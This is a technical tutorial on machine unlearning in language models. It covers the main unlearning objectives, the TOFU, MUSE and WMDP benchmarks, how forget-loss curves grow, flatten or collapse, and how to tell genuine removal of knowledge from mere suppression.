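# Loss Curves and Weight Changes in Language Model Unlearning

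## What happens in an unlearning run and what to record

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that chosen training material no longer affects its output. Developers may want this because Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, because publishers object to models that reproduce their books, or because a model has knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. They could train a new model without the material, but repeating that for every request is far too expensive for a large language model. Instead, they usually train the existing model a little further, with an objective that makes the unwanted material less likely and preserves the model's other behavior.

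An unlearning run produces two kinds of evidence. Loss curves show, step by step, how well the model still predicts the unwanted material and the material worth keeping. Weight changes show which of the model's internal numbers moved and by how much. Neither directly shows whether the knowledge is gone or has merely stopped appearing in the model's outputs, which is what a regulator or a safety team would want to know.

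### The model and its loss

A language model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over tokens. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. A model guessing evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.4, and a confidently wrong model can have a higher one, since the loss has no upper limit. The forget loss is this average over the forget set, the examples whose influence the model should lose. The retain loss is the same average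 over the retain set, examples that represent everything the model should keep. A good run raises the forget loss and leaves the retain loss low.

The gradient of a loss gives the rate at which the loss would change as each weight changes. Each step of ordinary training moves the weights a small distance against the gradient to reduce the loss, and the learning rate controls that distance. Gradient ascent moves the weights in the opposite direction to increase the loss. The norm of the gradient is its length, which roughly measures how strongly a batch of examples affects the weights. An epoch is one pass through the data.

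The weights are arranged in a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer takes a vector for every token position and adds another vector to it. Its attention part brings in information from other positions, and its MLP (multilayer perceptron) part then transforms each position separately. These vectors are the model's activations, and one of the methods below works on them directly.

### One objective and five methods

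Most gradient-based methods fit a single template, which Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write as

$$\min_\theta \; L_f(\theta) + \lambda\, L_r(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $L_f$ is the forget objective, $L_r$ is a retain term, and $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much the retain term counts. The retain term is usually the retain loss. The common alternative is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities on retain text have drifted from the original model's.

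In the formulas below, $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability the current model gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$ is the same probability in the original model, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the forget set.

Gradient ascent minimises the forget loss with its sign flipped:

$$L_f = \mathbb{E}[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)]$$

Nothing bounds this quantity from below, which is why a run can diverge.

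GradDiff (gradient difference) combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. It minimises $-L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}$, where $L_{\text{forget}}$ and $L_{\text{retain}}$ are the losses on the two sets and $\lambda$ is the weight on the retain loss. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) weights the two terms equally and draws one random retain example for every forget example.

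Negative preference optimization, or NPO, comes from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*. They borrowed a method that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and kept only the rejected half:

$$L_f = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right)\right]$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. NPO's push against the forget answers weakens as they become less likely than they were in the original model. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

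SimNPO is Fan and colleagues' revision. It drops the original model from the formula and divides by the answer's length $|y|$ instead:

$$L_f = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

The margin $\gamma$ is normally zero. Fan and colleagues argue that NPO's comparison with the original model makes training focus too much on answers that model barely knew and too little on those it had memorised strongly.

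Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, leaves token probabilities alone and pushes a chosen layer's activations on forget text towards a fixed random vector. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a systematic review of the field, give the full objective as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_f}\left\| h_\theta^{(l)}(x_f) - c\,u \right\|^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x_r}\left\| h_\theta^{(l)}(x_r) - h_{\mathrm{ref}}^{(l)}(x_r) \right\|^2$$

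where $h^{(l)}$ is the activation at layer $l$, $u$ is the random vector, $c$ sets its length, and $\alpha$ does the job of $\lambda$. The second term holds activations on retain text near their original values. An early version of the method went by the name CUT and took its target direction from pairs of contrasting prompts.

The forget objective and the forget loss are different quantities, and confusing them makes a training log easy to misread. Under gradient ascent they differ only in sign. With the common setting $\beta = 0.1$, the NPO objective starts at $20 \ln 2 \approx 13.9$ for any model and data, because the unlearned model is still identical to the original and the ratio of their probabilities is 1. It then falls towards zero as the forget loss rises. RMU's objective measures squared distances between activations and doesn't involve probabilities. Objective values therefore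 can't be meaningfully compared across methods, but forget losses can if they are computed the same way each time.

### TOFU, MUSE and WMDP

Most of the published curves come from three benchmarks. For TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. They then fine-tuned existing models on these pairs, which means training them further on a small, specific dataset. Fine-tuning raised the word overlap between the correct answers and those of Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion weights, from 0.36 to 0.98. The unlearning task is to remove what the model learned about 1%, 5% or 10% of the invented authors and keep the rest. The largest split, forget10, covers 20 authors and 400 pairs. Separate questions about real authors and general world facts test whether unlearning also damaged less closely related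 knowledge.

MUSE uses real text. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, built one task from BBC articles published after August 2023, with 0.8 million tokens to forget and 1.6 million to retain. Their other task takes the Harry Potter novels as the forget set and a fan wiki about the same stories as the retain set. This is an awkward pairing, since the two sets describe one fictional world, but it resembles what a rights holder might ask for. The benchmark scores six properties:

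- whether the model still recites the text;
- whether it answers questions about it;
- whether an outsider can tell that the text was in the training data;
- how well the model does on retained material;
- how the method copes with larger forget sets;
- how it copes with several requests in a row.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security with four-option multiple-choice questions, so random guessing scores 25%. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) puts the public release at 3,668 questions, while one version of the original paper, *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), gives 4,157. The questions only approximate the dangerous material, and the paper's reviewers removed the sensitive ones. Researchers take an off-the-shelf model, without first teaching it the material, and try to unlearn what it picked up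 in pretraining, the long first phase of training on web-scale text. The forget set consists of related technical documents, but the score comes from the questions, so a rising forget loss doesn't guarantee a falling score, and the record should include both.

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) brought the three benchmarks into one code base and released more than 450 trained models with it. They found no consensus on how to evaluate unlearning and described evaluation as arguably as hard as unlearning itself.

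### The retrained reference

The forget loss can rise without limit, so a run needs a target for it. The standard target is the forget loss of the retrained reference, a model trained the same way but without the forget set.

For TOFU, training a reference model without the forgotten data takes little compute, because the researcher only has to fine-tune the base model on the retained authors. The forgotten authors exist only in the dataset, so the base model cannot have seen them. MUSE also starts from models that have not seen the forgotten data. For the BBC articles it uses Llama-2-7B, which was released before they were published, and for the novels it uses a model whose pretraining data did not contain the books.

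The target for unlearning is the retrained reference's score on the forget set, which is above zero. On TOFU's 5% split, Fan and colleagues report that the original model gives the forget answers a length-normalized probability of 0.99, compared with 0.15 for the retrained reference and 0.00 for a model after gradient ascent. The corresponding loss is about 0.01 for the original and 1.9 for the reference, and far higher after gradient ascent. The reference's answers about authors it was not trained on still score 0.39 for word overlap with the correct answers, presumably because a good answer repeats names and phrases from the question. On the MUSE news task, the original model scores 63.9 on questions about the forget articles and the retrained reference still scores 33.1. Lee and colleagues call it under-unlearning when the loss ends below the reference's and over-unlearning when it ends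 above. Either one can reveal that the text was in the training data.

Knowledge from pretraining rarely comes with such a reference, partly because training one is expensive and few outsiders hold the full training data of the models they study. It is also unclear which text to leave out. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, searched one training corpus for the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up". Five-word sequences found elsewhere in the corpus covered 94.2% of the song, and the matching text lay in at least 147 documents. Web pages that echo the song include a code file, a news report about a flash mob and a restaurant review. Another song in their study quotes a poem from 1910, so part of its text was circulating a century before the song's release. Anyone training a model "without the song" would have to decide whether to remove the restaurant review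 and the poem too, and each decision yields a different reference.

This difficulty fully applies to WMDP. Researchers usually compare a model's WMDP accuracy after unlearning with the original model's accuracy and with the 25% expected from blind guessing. Chance accuracy is a doubtful target because a model that had never read the hazardous documents could probably still work out some answers from ordinary biology.

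Benchmarks with a clean reference, such as TOFU and MUSE, test facts learned in a short round of fine-tuning, which may not behave like facts from pretraining. Ren and colleagues point out that newly fine-tuned facts tend to fade under further training of any kind, so part of a drop on these benchmarks may come from that fading rather than from the forget objective. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, compared the two kinds of knowledge and concluded that tests on fine-tuned facts may overstate how robust unlearning is.

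### Removal and suppression

Ren and colleagues classify unlearning methods by their aim. Removal-intended methods, such as gradient ascent, GradDiff and NPO, aim to eliminate the model's internal knowledge of the forget set. Suppression-intended methods, such as RMU and training a model to reply "I don't know", restrict the model's output but accept that it may still encode the material. The distinction helps in choosing a method but doesn't establish what the method achieved. Ren and colleagues argue that gradient ascent ends up as suppression, because the trained model treats forget material in a prompt as a cue to answer badly. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes three levels of unlearning: the model doesn't produce the material under normal prompting, its internal representations of the material are weakened, or it is equivalent to a retrained model. It similarly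 places most gradient-based methods at the lowest level.

Removal and suppression have to be defined by outcomes if a test is to be able to contradict a claim of either. Removal means that the weights give no advantage over the retrained reference in producing or relearning the forget material. Suppression means that the model has stopped producing the material, but its weights still make it easy to recover. A relearning test distinguishes the two by training the unlearned model briefly and measuring how much of the forget material returns. Where a retrained reference exists, it should go through the same training, because any model can learn the material with enough training. If the unlearned model recovers more of the material than the reference learns, that indicates suppression.

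Researchers do not agree that this is the right test, or even about what it should test for.

Some researchers judge unlearning by how closely the result matches retraining. Ren and colleagues define unlearning as bringing the model's output distribution as close as possible to that of the retrained reference. TOFU's main score uses a statistical test to check whether the unlearned model and the reference rate true answers against false ones in the same pattern. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that when a model has gone through several training stages, as modern models do, its behaviour during unlearning depends on the order of those stages. A method that uses only forget-set gradients and has no access to that history therefore cannot always match retraining. This result applies to gradient ascent or NPO used alone but not, as stated, to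 GradDiff, which also uses retain-set gradients. Another concern is that two models can give the same answers on a test set while storing different information in their weights.

Deeb and Roger go to the weights directly. Suppose the model once learned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948 and not 1949. If unlearning has removed this fact, the final weights should be no different, apart from the randomness of training, from those that would have resulted had the true answer been 1949. Formally, if $Y$ is the answer and $U(\theta)$ the unlearned weights, removal requires that the mutual information between them be zero:

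$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge. No one can compute the quantity for a real model, so researchers estimate it by splitting a set of independent facts in two, retraining the unlearned model on one part and testing it on the other. The retraining facts give no information about the test facts, so any knowledge the model recovers of the test facts must have been in the weights. In the experiments, retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on pretrained facts.

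*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) adopts this standard but applies it to the whole forget set. Taken literally, that is too strict, since even a retrained reference carries some information about a forget set that shares facts or phrasing with the retain set. The version with unguessable facts is more defensible, but a model with scrambled weights would pass it perfectly, so the retain loss is also needed to check that the model still performs well on the retain set.

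A more practical standard is resistance to relearning, measured as the number of steps or examples a model needs before the material returns. Deeb and Roger object that this count means little without a baseline, and that some defences slow down all fine-tuning, so a model may resist relearning while still containing the knowledge. Dorna and colleagues supply a baseline by checking whether the unlearned model relearns the material faster than a model that never saw the data. This works on TOFU, but WMDP has no retrained reference model, so the objection about the baseline still applies there.

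The definitions reflect a dispute about how much removal matters. Ren and colleagues suggest that data-protection law may require removal, while suppression could be enough for filtering harmful knowledge. Suppression does seem enough for harmful knowledge when people use a model through a company's interface and see only its outputs. That view is much less convincing once the weights are public and anyone can train them further, and hazardous knowledge is the case that led Deeb and Roger to ask for removal.

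### What to save from a run

All the later measurements depend on material that is cheap to keep during the run and hard or impossible to reconstruct afterwards:

- The forget loss and the retain loss at every step, on fixed samples and averaged per token, in addition to whatever objective the optimiser minimises. The log should also give $\lambda$ and the method's other constants, the learning rate and the batch size.
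- The gradient norms, with separate values for the forget term and the retain term. A single norm for the sum can look small when two large gradients cancel.
- Checkpoints, at least one per epoch and more in the early steps. Some GradDiff runs on TOFU zigzag: utility falls sharply as forgetting improves, then recovers as forgetting fades, and the final weights show none of this. MUSE's stopping rule also needs checkpoints, because it takes the first epoch at which performance on retained material drops below the retrained reference, or the tenth epoch if that never happens.
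- The original weights, at full precision. The weight change ΔW is the unlearned weights minus these, and both NPO and RMU refer back to the original model during training.
- A retrained reference, if the training data allows one, made from the same base model with the same settings.

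## Reading the forget loss under gradient ascent

Gradient ascent is the simplest forget objective. Its forget loss barely moves at first, then climbs steeply, and then rises in a nearly straight line until the run ends. Most of this shape comes from the softmax, the function that turns the model's final scores into probabilities.

### Why the curve starts flat and never levels off

At every position the model computes one score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

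$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If $y$ is the correct token, the loss at that position is $\ell = -\log p_y$, and it changes with the logits at these rates:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_y} = -(1-p_y), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i} = p_i \quad (i \neq y)$$

A gradient ascent step of size $\eta$ on the logits therefore lowers the correct token's logit by $\eta(1-p_y)$ and raises every other logit by $\eta p_i$. The factor $1-p_y$ is 0.01 when the correct token's probability is 0.99, 0.5 when it is 0.5, and 0.999 when it is 0.001. In ordinary training, this factor makes the changes to the correct token's logit shrink as the model learns the answer. Gradient ascent reverses the step but keeps the factor, so the changes are small while the model still knows the answer and keep growing as it forgets.

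With a vocabulary of two tokens and steps of size 1 acting directly on the logits, the correct token's probability takes more than fifty steps to fall from 0.99 to 0.5, but only about three more to fall to 0.01. After that, its logit drops by almost 1 per step while the other token's rises by almost 1, so the loss grows without limit by almost 2 per step. Zhang and colleagues find the same linear growth in a linear classifier with any number of classes. Once the classifier has stopped predicting an example's label, the gradient for that example stays the same size.

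A flat start is therefore not a reason to raise the learning rate, since a higher rate also makes the steep part steeper. Real runs may also leave the flat part sooner than the two-token model does, because Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, which enlarges small gradients.

*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) describes the same problem in terms of "inverse confidence". The gradient of $\log p$ is the gradient of $p$ divided by $p$, so the tokens that the model has already unlearned get the most weight. To correct this, the paper multiplies each token's log-probability by the token's current probability. If training treats that multiplier as a constant, the push becomes $p(1-p)$, which peaks at 0.25 when $p$ is one half and falls toward zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1.

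### Where the lost probability goes

Probabilities sum to 1, so other tokens gain whatever the correct one loses. Suppose the correct token has probability 0.7 and its two competitors have 0.2 and 0.1. One step of size 1 changes the three logits by −0.3, +0.2 and +0.1. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its change gives 0.519, 0.244 and 0.111. These sum to 0.873, and dividing by that sum gives about 0.59, 0.28 and 0.13. The stronger competitor has gained 0.08 and the weaker one 0.03. Further steps widen the gap:

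| Steps | Correct token | Stronger competitor | Weaker competitor | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 2.52 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 4.06 |
| 6 | 0.003 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 5.86 |
| 7 | 0.0004 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 7.78 |

The weaker competitor gains for three steps and then loses more than it gained. For small steps, a competitor $i$ gains only if

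$$p_i > \sum_{j \neq y} p_j^2 - p_y(1-p_y)$$

At the start the right-hand side is negative, so both competitors gain. After three steps the right-hand side has reached 0.19, just above the weaker competitor's 0.18, so that competitor no longer gains. The strongest competitor always meets the condition, because the sum of the squares can't exceed the largest of the probabilities.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They prove that in a softmax classifier with fixed input features, pushing down a class always lowers its probability and raises that of the most probable other class. Whether the remaining classes rise or fall depends on the starting distribution. In a simulation with 50 classes, pushing down the most probable class moved its probability to three others that were already fairly likely and left the rest almost unchanged.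 Pushing down a class with a probability of about 0.00001 raised the probability of the top class and lowered that of all the others, including those three.

An unlearning run passes through both situations. The forget answers start out as the model's most probable ones, so early steps mostly raise the probability of plausible alternatives. Once the forget answers are improbable, each further step concentrates the distribution on whatever is already most probable.

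Ren and Sutherland's evidence from language models comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer and lowers that of a rejected one. Over eight epochs, the total log-probability of the model's own top-choice tokens rose from −113 to −63, while the other responses they tracked became less likely. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) reports a similar shift in unlearning, where both gradient ascent and NPO at first raised the likelihood of responses that were already likely. These responses tended to be close in meaning to the forgotten answer. The forget loss measures only the likelihood of the exact wording, so it can rise during this phase while the model still outputs the fact in other words.

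Accounts of the later phase differ. *ReLearn* (2025) describes a "probability seesaw" in Llama 2. The second-ranked token first becomes the most likely, which may itself reveal something sensitive, and continued suppression then spreads probability over random tokens. Gemma, which began with a single strong peak, ended up with a more even distribution. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, found the opposite on questions about hazardous biology. After gradient ascent or NPO, the first token of the answer had extremely low entropy, meaning that nearly all the probability was on very few tokens, often rare or irrelevant ones. The softmax produces an even spread at first when no competitor stands out, so the results may differ because unlearning went further in one case than in the other. The models and questions also differed, so neither result can be assumed to hold for a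 new run. Saving the entropy along with the forget loss would show whether the distribution spreads out or narrows in that run.

### What shared weights change

The calculation so far moves the logits directly. Training moves weights, and the same weights produce the logits in every context. Ren and Sutherland express the effect of one ordinary training step on an example $x_u$ on the predictions for another example $x_o$ as

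$$\Delta \log \pi(y|x_o) \approx -\eta\, A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, G(x_u, y_u)$$

$G$ is the vector of pushes derived above. $K$, the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how strongly a weight change that alters the logits for $x_u$ also alters those for $x_o$. $A$ converts the logit changes for $x_o$ into changes in log-probability. Gradient ascent flips the sign of the whole expression.

When $K$ is large, a step on one example also changes the model's predictions on the other. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, training on a 4 also raises the probability of "4" for similar-looking images, such as 9s. In unlearning, lowering the probability of a city's name in a forget answer would tend to lower it in other biographies, and lowering the probability of a common word such as "the" would affect ordinary English. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* tracked this damage through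 a gradient ascent run and found that the harm to other data matched the effect on the forget set in both scale and trend. GradDiff adds a retain term to counter this damage.

Shared weights also make the step sizes in the examples above hard to convert to a real learning rate. In Ren and Sutherland's classifier, the effective step is the learning rate times the squared length of the feature vector, so two runs with the same learning rate can move at very different speeds. Their proof assumes fixed features, but unlearning a language model usually changes them.

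### A scale for the forget loss

Guessing evenly over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens gives a loss of $\ln V$, or about 11.8 for Llama 3's 128,256 tokens.

A model that was never trained on the forget data has a much lower loss than uniform guessing would give. The retrained reference that Fan and colleagues measured on TOFU had a loss of only about 1.9. The loss is much higher on some tokens. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines the position in each answer where the model is least certain. For retrained references of three Llama 3 sizes, the average log-odds of the correct token there, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, lay between about −5.7 and −6.2. That corresponds to a probability of 0.2% to 0.3% and a loss of about 6, still only half of the uniform-guessing level.

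When the forget loss is above 11.8, the model gives the correct token less probability than a uniform random guess would. If the loss on unrelated text is also above 11.8, the model has broken down and assigns most of its probability to irrelevant tokens on any text. If only the forget loss is that high, the model is avoiding the correct tokens in particular. It can do so consistently only if its weights still distinguish those tokens from the rest, so they retain some information about the forget set.

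A single token can also push an average past the line. Among the unlearned models in Yin and colleagues' study, the least probable correct token had a probability of about $10^{-32}$, which is a loss of 74. In a five-token answer, one such token raises the average loss above 16 even if the other four each have a loss of 2. Logging the median token loss alongside the mean would show when this happens.

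Outsiders can detect over-suppression with membership inference tests, which try to tell whether a text was in the training data. A result of 0.5 means the tests do no better than chance. Yin and colleagues added their own objective, which keeps lowering the probability of forget answers after other methods have stopped. On MUSE's news task, the average distance from 0.5 across five tests was 0.028 without this objective and 0.228 with it. The signal was reversed, with the forget texts standing out because the model had become unusually bad at predicting them.

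A multiple-choice experiment by Gu and colleagues also distinguishes avoidance from ignorance. They added "I don't know" as a fifth option to hazardous-biology questions, and models unlearned with methods from the gradient ascent family chose it very often. The models chose the fifth option about as often when it read "I like the weather in California". When the researchers shuffled the options, the models chose "I don't know" only about 20% of the time, as expected by chance (19.2% for NPO, for example). The models had seemed to admit ignorance because they had learned to avoid the first four positions.

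### How a run collapses

Zhang and colleagues called the usual end of a gradient ascent run "catastrophic collapse". They ran gradient ascent on TOFU's 5% split for ten epochs. Model utility, the benchmark's combined score for everything the model should keep, quickly dropped to zero, and the model's answers turned into gibberish. Forget quality, which compares the unlearned model with the retrained reference, improved very briefly and then dropped too. This drop in forget quality is expected from the scale above, since a run that continues past the reference's level becomes less like the reference with every step.

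Yin and colleagues left plain gradient ascent out of their main comparison of fourteen methods because it never converges, and show it separately as a counterexample. The answer margin, which is the log-probability of the correct token minus that of its strongest competitor, fell without limit. The retain loss reached the hundreds within roughly ten steps, and utility was 0.000 when they evaluated the model. The plotted run used one example at a time and started from a checkpoint already trained with a variant of NPO, so the ten steps are a poor guide to how soon another run would fail. The size of the retain loss is more informative. A loss of 100 is more than eight times the level for uniform guessing, which means the model was confidently wrong about text it was not asked to forget.

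Squeezing and shared weights together offer an explanation. If steps on many forget examples all raise the same few tokens, and the weights carry that change into every context, those tokens become the most probable everywhere. *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines collapse as this state, in which one token has a probability near 1 in almost all contexts. Such a model generates repetitive text, which fits the strings of repeated symbols that Gu and colleagues saw after NPO.

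Collapse also undermines the intuition behind the method, that ascent runs training backwards. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* points out that ascending on the forget set doesn't invert the original training, because the model learned those examples mixed in with everything else. Ascent on those examples alone moves the weights to values they never had during training.

### What learning rate, clipping and early stopping can fix

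Lowering the learning rate mainly stretches the forget loss curve horizontally. With small enough steps, plain gradient ascent follows almost the same path through the weights at any learning rate, and the forget loss has no maximum where it could settle. A lower rate makes it easier to stop near a chosen point. It also avoids some of the damage that large steps cause, because the softmax responds exponentially to changes in the logits and, as Ren and Sutherland show, a larger rate amplifies all the trends in squeezing.

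Gradient clipping shrinks any gradient whose norm exceeds a set limit. The gradient of a token's loss with respect to its logits has a norm of at most $\sqrt{2}$, so any larger gradient norm comes from how sensitively the logits respond to the weights. Clipping prevents a single batch from wrecking the model, but it keeps the direction of the step, so the forget loss still climbs at a bounded pace. Capping each token's loss would do more to limit the climb, because a token whose loss has passed the cap would stop contributing to the gradient.

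Early stopping helps because the path can pass close to the retrained reference before it diverges. Zhang and colleagues found that this window is short. Averaging the loss over tokens also makes it hard to stop at the right time. In the two-token model, suppose one answer token starts at probability 0.5 and the other at 0.99. Their average loss passes 1.9, the reference's level on TOFU, at the third step, when the first token has a loss of 4.3 and the second is still at 0.01. After ten steps the losses are about 18 and 0.01, so the average of 9 is far from both. In a real network, shared weights would bring the two losses closer together, but strongly memorised answers can still be intact when the average matches the reference's. Choosing the stopping point also requires a reference, which WMDP doesn't have.

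### Label smoothing and memorising first

Two recent proposals change the direction of training. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) combines each forget example with $K-1$ "normal" ones. On TOFU these are the most similar examples from the retain set, or a reply such as "I don't know" when nothing is similar enough. Given a smoothing rate $r$, the forget example has weight $-(1-\frac{K-1}{K}r)$ and each normal example has weight $-\frac{r}{K}$, where negative weights mean forgetting and positive weights mean learning. At $r=0$ the method is plain gradient ascent.

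The sign of $r$ determines whether the model learns or forgets the normal examples. With $K=4$ and $r=-0.4$, the forget example has weight −1.3 and each normal example has +0.1, so the model learns the normal examples while forgetting the target more strongly. A positive $r$ weakens the forgetting of the target and makes the model forget the normal examples too. Most of the gains in the experiments came at negative rates, where the method resembles GradDiff with carefully chosen retain examples. The method can redirect a run, but the forget term remains unbounded, so the run can still diverge.

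Huang and colleagues avoid ascent altogether. They first train the original model, with weights $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$, to memorise the forget set even better, using ordinary descent and a term that holds its predictions on the retain set steady. This gives weights $\theta_{\mathrm{mem}}$. They then move the original weights in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{for}} = \theta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} - \theta_{\mathrm{mem}})$$

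The training part is stable because the loss can't fall below zero. The extrapolation relies on the model behaving almost linearly near its original weights, so that reversing a memorising step produces a forgetting step. Huang and colleagues prove that the descent phase converges without collapse under certain assumptions, but the proof covers $\theta_{\mathrm{mem}}$, not the extrapolated model that would be used in practice. Because of the softmax, answers that already have a probability of 0.99 produce almost no gradient when the model trains on them again, so $\theta_{\mathrm{mem}}$ may carry the least information about the facts the model has learned best.

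Both papers report results on TOFU. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test comparing the unlearned model with the retrained reference. It is 1 for the reference, and a value below 0.05 means the test distinguishes the two models. The repaired columns show results at the smoothing rate with the best forget quality for Pang and colleagues, and at $\alpha=4$ for Huang and colleagues.

| Study and model | Forget quality, gradient ascent | Forget quality, repaired | Utility, original | Utility, gradient ascent | Utility, repaired |
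|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Pang and colleagues, OPT-2.7B | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Pang and colleagues, Phi-1.5B | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Huang and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | 0.014 | 0.063 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Huang and colleagues, Phi-1.5B | 0.021 | 0.058 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Label smoothing clearly helped one of the three models and did not improve the largest model's forget quality, although Pang and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. They also tried nine smoothing rates, and the best of nine tends to look good partly by luck. Extrapolation gave smaller gains that barely exceed 0.05. Doubling $\alpha$ to 8 cut forget quality on Llama-2-7B to 0.032 and slightly lowered utility, so $\alpha$ also needs tuning.

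A bigger limitation is that plain gradient ascent hadn't collapsed in any of these runs. The utility columns show that it kept at least 94% of the original utility. Pang and colleagues used TOFU's smallest split, which has only 40 question-answer pairs to forget. These comparisons therefore show how the repairs affect a run that ended before the steep damage, but not whether either repair would have prevented the collapse that Zhang and colleagues saw over ten epochs on a forget set five times as large.

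## Reading a forget loss that levels off

Under NPO, the forget loss climbs, then rises more and more slowly until the curve looks flat. The objective itself causes much of this flattening, and the loss can level off well away from the retrained reference, so a flat curve does not show that the run is finished.

### How NPO's push fades

Let $r = \pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$ be an answer's current probability divided by its original probability. NPO's objective for that answer is then $\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1+r^\beta)$. The original probability is a constant, so the gradient of $r^\beta$ is $\beta r^\beta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$, and the chain rule gives

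$$\nabla_\theta L_f = \frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$$

The second factor is the gradient that gradient ascent uses, so NPO pushes each answer in the same direction as gradient ascent, scaled by a weight. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is 1 at the start, about 0.54 after the answer's log-probability has fallen by 10, and about 0.013 after it has fallen by 50.

These falls are totals for the whole answer, while a forget loss curve usually shows an average per token. If the loss has risen by 1 per token, the log-probability of a ten-token answer has fallen by 10, and the answer still gets more than half the original push. A fifty-token answer has fallen by 50 and gets almost none. *CALIBURN* (2026) criticises NPO and SimNPO on this point, because a weight on the whole sequence can't adjust training token by token. Once one name in an answer has become extremely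 improbable, the push on every other token in that answer shrinks too.

Zhang and colleagues proved how much the weight slows a run in a simple setting. They considered a logistic classifier with two classes, trained by plain gradient descent on $n$ forget examples without a retain term. The theorem assumes that

- there are no more forget examples than weights, and the inputs are linearly independent;
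- the starting weights and the inputs have bounded length, and no input is close to zero;
- the inputs are nearly orthogonal, with no inner product between two of them larger than a constant divided by $n$.

Let $D_t$ measure how far the classifier's logits on the forget examples have moved after $t$ steps of size $\eta$. Up to constant factors,

$$D_t \approx \frac{\eta t}{\sqrt{n}} \;\;\text{(gradient ascent)}, \qquad D_t \approx \sqrt{n}\,\log\!\left(1+\frac{c\,\eta t}{n}\right) \;\;\text{(NPO, with } \eta \le 1)$$

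Because the examples are nearly orthogonal, each evolves almost independently of the others. When an answer's log-probability has fallen by $u$, its weight is roughly proportional to $e^{-\beta u}$, so $u$ grows roughly like the logarithm of time. With $\beta = 0.1$, each further fall of 10 in log-probability eventually takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the previous one.

A logarithm has no maximum, so in this setting NPO keeps slowing down but never stops. Language models seem to behave similarly. Fan and colleagues measured how far the predictions moved from the original model's on TOFU's 5% split and found roughly logarithmic growth for both NPO and SimNPO. It therefore helps to plot the forget loss against the logarithm of the step number. A straight line means the run is still changing at the rate expected under NPO. If the curve flattens even on this plot, something other than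 NPO's usual slowdown is limiting the run.

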